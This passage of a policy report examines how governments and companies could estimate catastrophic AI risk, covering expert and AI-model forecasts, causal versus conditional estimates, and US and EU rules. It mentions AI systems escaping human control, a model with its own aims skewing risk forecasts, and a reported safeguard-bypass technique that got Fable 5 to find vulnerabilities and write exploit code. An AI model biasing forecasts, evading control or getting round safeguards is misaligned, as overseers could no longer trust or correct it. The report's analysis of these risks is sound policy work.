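Three holders are safest here. If the chance of misuse were one in a million per holder, the safest number would rise only to five, but 1,000 holders would carry a risk of just 0.1%. So the dispute over whether to have a handful of holders or thousands is largely about how much harm a single holder could do. That can differ between models, since releasing one that can help someone build a weapon is like the first case, and releasing one that can't is like the second.

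Supporters of having few holders assume that those few would be trustworthy and well supervised, an assumption the table leaves out. Supporters of having many assume that one honest holder can stop a dishonest one. But a holder with a large enough lead could seize power whatever the others did, and adding weaker rivals would then increase misuse without adding protection. Attackers may also have an advantage over defenders, as many of the LEAP forecasters who expected high cybercrime losses believed. Having more holders can also intensify a race. The 272 experts gave competitive dynamics between developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030.

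### Thresholds and interactions

Small changes in AI systems can have large effects if they cross a threshold. Cheating in a network is a simple example. Suppose each cheating agent has six neighbours and a 15% chance of converting each one. It produces 0.9 new cheats on average, each of those produces 0.9 more, and so on, for a total of

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the chance of conversion rises to 20%, each cheat produces an average of 1.2 more, and cheating can spread until there are no agents left to convert. A test could put the chance at 15% when it is slightly higher, or a small update to the model could raise it soon after the test. Either could lead to thousands of cheats instead of the ten expected from the test result.

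Loss of control may also have thresholds. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, analyse it as a matter of degree. An AI system that ignores one instruction and one that nobody can switch off have both escaped control to some extent, but people can recover from the first. The important threshold for a severity curve is the point at which recovery stops being possible.

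To find out which thresholds matter, a regulator first has to know how a particular disaster would happen. Chin classifies six catastrophic risks from AI along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful, whether humans or AI systems act, whether one agent or many are involved, whether the causes form a simple chain, whether the harm spills over to outsiders, and whether it follows directly or through a further event. Four of these dimensions bear most on autonomy and concentration:

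| Risk | Intended? | Who acts | Agents | Chain of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | yes | humans | one | simple |
| Cyberattack | yes | varies | one | simple |
| Sudden loss of control | varies | AI | one | simple |
| Gradual loss of control | no | varies | many | complex |
| Environmental damage | no | varies | varies | simple |
| Conflict between states | no | varies | varies | complex |

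Some of Chin's labels are odd. He describes the harm from biological weapons as mostly confined to those involved, although most victims of a pandemic would not have been involved. He assigns no probabilities or severities, so a regulator can use the classification to look for missing risks but not to rank risks.

Evidence about capability, autonomy and concentration is of very uneven quality:

| Relation | Kind of evidence |
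|---|---|
| The length of software tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold a year | measured |
| Experienced users let a coding agent do more without approval | measured, for one product |
| Agents cheat more after seeing an accepted cheat | measured, on programming problems |
| Rapid progress makes a global catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050 | experts' opinion |
| Rapid progress endangers democracies | experts' opinion |
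| Unsupervised agents cause larger losses | argued, with some incidents as examples |
| Shared models make failures rarer but larger | follows from assumptions about how failures are shared |
| Spreading control reduces the danger of tyranny but increases misuse | argued |

All the measured relations concern how AI systems and their users behave, while every relation that involves deaths or the loss of democracy is based on opinion or argument.

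Capability, autonomy and concentration also affect each other, sometimes in ways that reduce losses. A company that runs one model for 1,000 sites can withdraw it from all of them when it discovers a fault, whereas nobody can recall a model that 1,000 companies have downloaded. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of developing a fault this year, which would cost each of 1,000 sites $1 million an hour. If withdrawing the centrally run model takes one hour and fixing the downloaded copies takes 48, the expected loss is $10 million for the centrally run model and $480 million for the downloaded one.

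| Arrangement | Loss from one fault | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| One model, run centrally | $1 billion | $10 million |
| One model, downloaded by all | $48 billion | $480 million |
| Ten different models, each downloaded by 100 sites | $4.8 billion | $480 million |

Using ten models instead of one means each fault causes a tenth of the loss, but we should expect ten times as many faults, so the average loss doesn't change. Faster repair reduces both the loss per fault and the average loss. The centrally run model looks best on these figures, but the company that runs it could switch off all 1,000 sites at any time, and the table doesn't account for that power.

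## How much a policy would change the risk

A government deciding whether to move all 1,000 sites onto one centrally run model needs a policy-effect estimate, which is the risk with the policy minus the risk without it:

effect = P(doom with the policy) − P(doom without it).

A negative effect means that the policy makes doom less likely. Here are four invented advisers' estimates for the same treaty:

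| Adviser | Risk without the treaty | Risk with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| Hal | 3% | 1% | −2 points |
| Ines | 10% | 4% | −6 points |
| Jon | 10% | 11% | +1 point |

Gita's p(doom) is 13 times Hal's, but they agree that the treaty would save about 166 million lives in expectation. Ines and Jon have the same p(doom), but one should support the treaty and the other should oppose it.

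Gita and Hal can agree because some disputes about the total cancel when we subtract. Her extra 37 points might all come from dangers that the treaty wouldn't touch, in which case the decision doesn't depend on whether she is right about them. But subtracting doesn't remove every error. If both of Hal's figures are three times too high, his estimate of the effect is also three times too high.

Subtracting one risk estimate from another also works badly when the effect is small. Someone who would say 9% on one day and 11% on another can't detect a one-point effect by answering two separate questions. It is better to ask them directly how much the treaty would change the risk, and how.

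### Safeguards against engineered epidemics

In the clearest worked example, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills over 100,000 people. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, 78% of the experts had doctorates and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

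The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. The participants then considered 13 scenarios of what AI might be able to do by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

To study safeguards, the researchers used a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The experts' medians were:

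| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The other would be a law in the major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

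Together, the two safeguards would lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. Since an epidemic must kill at least 100,000 people to count, they would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, the safeguards would be worth having if they cost less than $8.5 billion a year. The break-even cost is probably much higher, because some epidemics would kill millions.

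If AI could not help non-experts make viruses, the same safeguards could remove at most the original 0.3 points of risk. Anyone estimating a policy's effect therefore has to state their other assumptions, especially those about what AI can do.

The experts thought it would be years before AI could do this much. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This matters a great deal for the 0.3%. An overall estimate is an average over futures with and without the capability, so an expert who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability must think there is at most a

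0.3 / 1.5 = 20%

chance of having it in time. When that expert learns that the capability already exists, the 0.3% is obsolete. It doesn't follow that the new figure should be 1.5%. Such an early pass may show that the test was easier than it looked, or that answering questions about experiments is a poor guide to helping a novice carry them out.

The safeguard figures are also opinions, and they assume that the safeguards exist and work. A minister would have to multiply the estimated effect by the chance that other countries enforce the screening law. The 1.25% and the 0.4% may also be different experts' answers, so the 0.85-point difference may not be any one expert's estimate. Despite these faults, the study gives her a named danger, a date, two measures she can vote for and an estimate of what they would achieve, none of which a p(doom) provides.

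### Forecasts by AI models

A survey of experts takes a long time to organise, and parts of this one were out of date within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), updates every week because AI models make the forecasts. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO in September. The project began with GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the four models with the highest eligible scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The headline forecast is the median of the four models' forecasts.

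AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, so these are not estimates of extinction. The last column gives the medians of the institute's human expert panel for a similar question:

| Deadline | AIRO, caused by AI | AIRO, any cause | Experts, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | not given |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 2% |
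| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so those two must add up to 12%, and neither can be below 4.5%. Opus 5's forecast is therefore well below the other three, and the mean of all four is 5.25%. A government that saw only the median could not tell that one of the best available models had given a forecast a quarter as high.

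AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. In September, the models' median forecast for the top score on the Epoch index in March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecast the risk assuming a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a 25% chance of being exceeded. The forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%, an increase of 0.2 percentage points, or at least 1.7 million more expected deaths.

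A policy that slowed AI down wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by a similar amount, because the models estimated the risk in futures where the score turns out to be high, and those futures may differ from others in more ways than the score. The same problem affects the preliminary forecasts for policy scenarios in AIRO's white paper. The institute describes its conditional forecasts as a way to study how policies shape the risk, but they can serve that purpose only if they capture what the policies cause.

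### What a record on short questions proves

The main reason to take AIRO seriously is the models' forecasting record. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test on real events. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and asks how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions.

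More capable language models may not be better at forecasting fast growth that might suddenly stop. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics, which a public-health intervention would later bring under control, and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. The more capable models did worse because they recognised the exponential growth and extended it further, which made their errors larger when the growth stopped. When the growth was linear, with the same kind of crash, the more capable models did better.

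They found the same pattern in data on Covid-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles. When Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, giving a median about seven million times too high. For measles, the more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead.

Yes-or-no questions hide this failure. If the question is whether prices will exceed some level, a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of seven million scores no worse than one whose estimate falls just on the wrong side of that level. ForecastBench asks yes-or-no questions, so a model could match superforecasters there and still have this weakness. AI progress is itself a fast-growing series, and a pause is meant to interrupt that growth.

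Another concern is that forecasts may overestimate the probability of rare events. About a thousand well-chosen questions could reveal this bias, if that many could be found. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, drew such questions from a city-building game. They saved each city at a certain point and played it forward 1,000 times with different random numbers, counting how often each event happened. For 940 events with an average probability of 1.5%, all 24 models gave estimates that were too high on average, ranging from 5% to 30% across models. The more capable models overestimated less.

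Part of this gap comes from choosing the questions by their true probability. Even an excellent forecaster who has read only a summary of a city will rate some of its rare events as fairly likely. The researchers also had the models reason very little, whereas AIRO's models do research first and will give probabilities as low as 0.01%. So the result doesn't show that AIRO's 6% is too high, but it does mean we can't assume that a good general record guarantees accurate small probabilities.

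Forecasters also have a poor record on AI. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Almost any policy's effect depends on what AI can do and when, so errors like this would carry over into estimates of the effect.

### Whether AI systems should assess AI risk

AI forecasters have a large advantage over human experts in this work because they don't get tired. A study of ten policies, five outcomes and four deadlines needs 200 conditional forecasts, and few experts would make the last hundred with much care. A government can also get new forecasts from the same models the day after a new law passes.

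Independence is a bigger worry than effort. In Kauk's survey of language models, 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, even though the models had no web access. AIRO's models do have web access, and what they find may be wrong. For example, the institute's launch post presents Dario Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within decades, but he hadn't mentioned extinction or a deadline. Averaging the answers of models that have read such figures partly counts human opinions again, including the misreported ones.

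All four models also come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose profits depend on how governments respond to the forecasts. A company could train its models to give reassuring numbers, and a model that had acquired aims of its own might give them without being trained to. The totals show no sign of this, since AIRO's forecast for 2050 is three times the human experts'. But bias would be harder to notice in an estimate of a policy's effect. If it changed the estimate for a strict rule from −0.8 points to −0.4, the number would not look strange, but the change would be enough to turn a government against the $50 trillion slowdown, which has to lower the risk by 0.6 points.

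AI forecasts are still worth considering, but these problems are reasons to include models from more developers, have people check the models' rationales, and compare the forecasts with those of humans who haven't seen them. Kauk suggests testing whether the models give similar estimates when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. A government should be much more reluctant to let an AI forecast automatically trigger or lift a restriction, because developers would then have a strong reason to influence the forecast.

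### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast estimates the extinction risk in futures where a policy is adopted, but a minister needs to know how adopting the policy would change that risk. A policy can reduce the risk even if the risk is higher in futures where it is adopted than in futures where it isn't, and the reverse is also possible.

Alexander explains the difference with an election. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The right answer may well be yes, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might last into 2027. A voter who took this as evidence that Democrats harm the economy would have cause and effect backwards. Prediction markets can't fix the problem, because they can pay out only on observable events, and nobody can observe what 2027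 would have been like if the election had gone the other way.

A pause in AI development could look harmful for the same reason. In this invented example, governments are far more likely to pause after a serious AI disaster, and a disaster is also a sign that AI is hard to control:

| | Chance | Chance of a pause | Risk of doom with a pause | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster happens | 10% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
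| No disaster | 90% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

The pause lowers the risk in both rows. But 64% of the futures with a pause are ones in which a disaster has happened, compared with about 2% of the futures without one. The risk in futures with a pause is

(0.08 × 20% + 0.045 × 1%) / 0.125 ≈ 13.2%,

and in futures without one it is

(0.02 × 30% + 0.855 × 2%) / 0.875 ≈ 2.6%.

A perfect conditional forecaster would report both figures, and a minister who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that pausing adds 10.5 points of risk. To find the effect of pausing, we have to calculate the risk if a pause were imposed in every future, whether or not there has been a disaster. That risk is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. The risk without any pause is 4.8%, so pausing lowers it by 1.9 points.

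Forecasters, including some on the LEAP panel, expect alarming events to prompt new rules. A workshop described in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* asked for the odds of a policy response with and without a "warning shot". Ferguson (2026) complained in *AIpocalypse Now* that in September 2026, calls to slow AI down came within days of an alarming television interview.

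The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. The United States and China would be more likely to sign an AI treaty if they were already on good terms, and good terms lower the risk of a reckless race even without a treaty. Some of the difference in risk between futures with and without the treaty would then come from those good terms rather than from the treaty.

Williams and colleagues held AI's abilities constant when they asked about safeguards, so governments' reactions to those abilities couldn't distort the comparison between 1.25% and 0.4%. Some distortion may remain, because an expert who imagines every major economy passing the same screening law may also imagine unusually competent governments.

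### Conditioning on more variables

Fixing one more fact before comparing is the general remedy that Alexander describes. A forecaster gives a separate estimate for each combination of circumstances, compares the policy with its absence inside each combination, and then averages the differences. For the pause, the difference is −10 points with a disaster and −1 without, so the average is

0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 points,

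which is the right answer.

Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. That is too many for a human panel to work through, but an AI forecaster could do it with some extra computing. McCaslin and colleagues used interviews to draw up conditional trees, which were a much smaller version of the idea. Alexander knows of at least one company that already tries something like the full method, but he knows of no study of how well it works.

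The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a circumstance that affects both the policy and the risk. For instance, governments might pause because of a secret intelligence report, which no public list of variables would include.

Adding the wrong variable can distort an estimate as much as omitting the right one. Suppose a pause works entirely by making AI less capable in 2035. It cuts the chance of highly capable AI from 80% to 20%, and doom is 10% likely with such AI and 2% likely otherwise. The pause then lowers the risk from 8.4% to 3.6%. But a forecaster who compares only futures with equally capable AI will find that the pause makes no difference, because the comparison holds fixed the only thing the pause changes. The extra variables should be ones settled before the government decides.

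Each of the 1,024 estimates also has to be good. When the institute tested AI models in about 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

### Tests in worlds that can be replayed

Researchers can't rerun history without a law to see what the law did, but they can rerun a game. The institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization in which rival powers expand, trade and fight. A researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and play both versions forward many times to find the true effect of the change.

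Lee and colleagues played eight Freeciv games to turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times. Models forecast a later event before and after being given one true fact about what lay ahead. When the fact mattered, the forecasts moved in the right direction about nine times out of ten. But the size of the changes was so far off that, on average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

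The same researchers asked models to predict the effect of a real policy, vaccination, in a simulated disease outbreak among 5,000 people. The models had to forecast infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of people received a vaccine on day 21. Every model in the main comparison beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models did better. But epidemics follow well-known equations, and without vaccination only seven of 24 models beat a forecast made from those equations.

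Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *CivWorldBench*. They made 11 kinds of change to saved Freeciv games, such as altering a treasury or one civilisation's attitude to another, and asked models how the game would then differ. A perfect prediction scored 1, and a prediction of no effect scored 0. None of the 11 models scored above 0, and nine scored below −0.3. The models usually predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but their estimates of its size were far off.

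The most worrying result was that models altered their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. The placebos were changes that the researchers had chosen because they would make almost no difference. A model that responds this way could forecast that any policy would reduce the risk from AI, simply because someone asked about it. The institute could check AIRO for this by including placebo policies, such as a law that moves the AI regulator to a different building, and it would be worth testing human experts the same way.

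Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to how well a model predicted the effects of interventions or gave advice. GLM-5.3 was the best of the 11 models at predicting quantities such as a civilisation's population, but it was below average at predicting whether an intervention would raise or lower them. In a small trial in which four models advised a player, Kimi K3 was the best at ordinary forecasting, but its advice helped the least. A government that chooses an AI adviser by its rank on a forecasting leaderboard may therefore be selecting for the wrong skill.

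Alexander argues that although the real world is harder to predict than Freeciv, the drop in performance from ordinary to causal questions may be similar in both. That seems plausible for errors of reasoning, such as reacting to a placebo, but less so for errors about how the world works. Freeciv has fixed rules that models may have read about, and nobody has such rules for superintelligence. If a model fails in the game, that is therefore good evidence that it will misjudge real policies, but success would be much weaker evidence that it will judge them well.

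### Policies that could raise the risk

Jon, who thought the treaty would add a point of risk, may have feared that it would hand the lead to careless developers.

Some invented numbers show when this would outweigh the benefits. Superintelligence carries a 5% risk of doom if a careful developer builds it first and a 20% risk if a careless one does. The careless currently have a 20% chance of being first, so the risk is

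0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

A pause gives researchers time to find better safety methods, which cut everyone's risk by a quarter, to 3.75% and 15%. But only careful developers obey it. The result depends on how likely the careless are to be first once the pause is in force:

| Chance that a careless developer is first | Risk with the pause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.6% | −1.4 points |
| 38% | 8% | none |
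| 60% | 10.5% | +2.5 points |

Anyone proposing a pause should therefore explain how it would keep that chance below 38%. *AI 2040*, a plan by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others to delay superintelligence until 2040, has separate supplements on verification and on covert AI projects. The plan would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. That should reduce the danger of tyranny but increase the danger of misuse, so an estimate of the plan's effect has to include both.

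An average can conceal a serious chance of making things worse. If there is a 70% chance that verification works and holds the careless to 25%, and a 30% chance that it fails and they reach 60%, the average effect of the pause is

0.7 × (−1.4) + 0.3 × 2.5 ≈ −0.25 points.

At $1 million a life, the pause would be worth about $21 trillion, less than half its $50 trillion cost. If the government knew that verification would work, the pause would be worth about $119 trillion. The government would therefore gain far more from testing whether inspectors can find a hidden data centre than from another survey on whether the risk without a pause is 8% or 9%.

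## What laws, governments and companies use in practice

Companies can comply with the main rules on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union without estimating the probability of human extinction. California and New York define a catastrophe by its size and by what the AI does. The EU asks companies to estimate probability but lets them express the estimate in words.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

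California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. Its definition of catastrophic risk has three conditions:

- There is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the company's model will materially contribute to the harm.
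- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

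The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same definition.

Only the severity condition contains numbers. Suppose a company finds that one model has a 10% chance of contributing to an accident that kills 60 people, and another has a 0.001% chance of killing everyone. The expected death toll is six for the first model and 83,000 for the second, but the definition doesn't require the company to treat the second as a greater concern. It also isn't clear that a 0.001% risk is "material".

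The definition also leaves out some of the routes to disaster described earlier. It requires a single incident, so it doesn't cover a slow weakening of society. Both states exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so the definition wouldn't cover a president who used AI to concentrate power by legal means.

Companies apply capability tests that they design themselves. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework. But a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a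 justification within 30 days.

The stricter first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), banned large developers from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". American courts sometimes judge whether a precaution was reasonable by asking if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. That is close to the break-even calculation, so a lawsuit under this version might have forced a court to weigh rough probabilities. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lawmakers removed the ban and a requirement for annual independent audits in March 2026.

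### The EU's code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission could enforce against them from August 2026 (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies to estimating "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. Companies can give the estimate as a range of percentages and a range of costs in euros, as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or as a single word such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore both write "unlikely" when one meant 0.1% and the other meant 20%.

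The decision to release a model depends mainly on capabilities. Each company must define measurable tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must explain why staying within certain tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or someone defeats its safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it before proceeding. CSET points out that companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance, which stops them from relaxing the standard when a release is due.

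Two of the code's less prominent requirements come closer to what a policymaker needs. Companies must compare the risk from a model with its safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out its full abilities, which gives a policy-effect estimate for the safeguards. They must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give this forecast as a probability distribution and draw on surveys of forecasters, so the EU has a use for capability forecasts, which people can later check.

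Officials can also say whether a risk is rising or falling without estimating its size. A 2026 document on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, warns that frontier models are increasing the "probability and severity of cyber incidents with systemic impact". A bank supervisor could cite that warning as a reason to test banks' defences sooner, but couldn't use it to calculate how much the banks should spend on them.

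### Company thresholds

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the EU's requirements with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies' 2025 versions relied mostly on capability tests. Anthropic's, for example, required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also described the harm it wanted to prevent as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither company set a maximum probability for such a disaster.

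xAI did set a numerical limit, but on its models' behaviour. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. This is easy to measure but says little about the risk. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that answer would help them kill anyone is a separate question.

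Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet through an observed or expected speed-up. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

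Safeguards take time to build, so companies have a good reason to act when they expect a capability, before they observe it. Suppose a capability grows tenfold in a year, as the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doing, and the matching safeguards take six months to build. A company that waits until it observes the capability at the threshold will have a model at about three times that level (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2) by the time the safeguards are ready. To have them ready on time, it has to start building them when it expects to cross the threshold in six months.

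However, outsiders can't check a company's expectation as they can check a test result. A company could just as easily announce that it did not expect to cross a threshold. Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence on this subject that METR had found most informative. If a company published a forecast with a date and a probability, people could at least compare it with what happened.

| Rule | Likelihood | Severity | Capability |
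|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | "foreseeable and material" | over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | company sets thresholds |
| Original RAISE Act | "unreasonable" | at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | company describes its tests |
| EU code | estimate required, words allowed | estimate required, words allowed | company sets measurable tiers |
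| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | no maximum | OpenAI gives a level | main test |

### The June 2026 directive

Governments can also act without any of these thresholds. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

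Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter did not detail the national security concern. Officials had described only verbally a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had used such a technique to get Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

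A senior government official gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming Anthropic's response to the problem. Fox also reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

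Neither side gave a probability of harm. The most useful estimate would have been of the suspension's effect, which depended on what attackers could do without Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the suspension prevented almost nothing that the Amazon report had demonstrated. If Fox's sources were right about the full hacking abilities, it might have prevented a great deal. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the suspension prevented little, but testers could settle the question in days, unlike any dispute about p(doom).

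The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the technique over 99% of the time. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change, so it still hasn't committed to a threshold.

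Anthropic acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on the discovery of a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. It proposed scoring each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. An official who used these scores in June would have had to compare Fable 5 with other models before acting.

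### Industries with numerical limits

Aviation regulators do set numerical limits. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They derived this from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million hours, a tenth of them caused by the aircraft's systems. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, so the limit for each is

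(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000.

Instead of testing a part for a billion hours, engineers measure how often components fail and calculate how often several would fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would quickly recognise and correct a fault in one flight-control system, but that system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

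The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Its engineering risk models draw on component failure records, and operating experience provides a rough check. Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered major core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the benchmark rate. Many of those reactors were outside the United States, but the comparison illustrates how operating experience can show that an industry is missing its target.

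Britain's Health and Safety Executive starts with the risk to an individual. For members of the public who live near a hazard, it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It has also proposed that the yearly chance of an accident at one industrial site killing 50 or more people should be below 1 in 5,000. California's lawmakers chose almost the same number of deaths but set no limit on their probability.

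National risk registers cover a wider range of dangers with less precision. The British government's 2023 register places scenarios such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The lowest level of likelihood is below 0.2% and the highest is above 25%, usually within five years, or within two for malicious attacks. Much of the evidence for floods and pandemics comes from past events, while estimates for attacks rely more on intelligence and expert judgement. Because the levels are broad, officials can rank scenarios without agreeing on exact probabilities.

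If we spread some of the extinction estimates from earlier sections evenly over their periods, we can compare them with both British scales:

| Estimate of extinction from AI | Risk per year | British limit of 1 in 10,000 | Likelihood on the risk register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | below | lowest level |
| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | above | lowest level |
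| Hubinger, 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | far above | second-highest level |

The risk that the superforecasters estimated would be tolerable under the Health and Safety Executive's standard for risks to individuals, but only if the developers had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. That standard is probably too lenient for extinction, which would kill everyone at once.

The risk register has the opposite problem, because its highest impact level begins at just over 1,000 deaths and so puts a severe flood and human extinction at the same level. It would also put the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates in the same box on its grid. The 2023 register left AI in general off the grid and listed it among the long-term, "chronic" risks.

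### Proposals for numerical limits on AI

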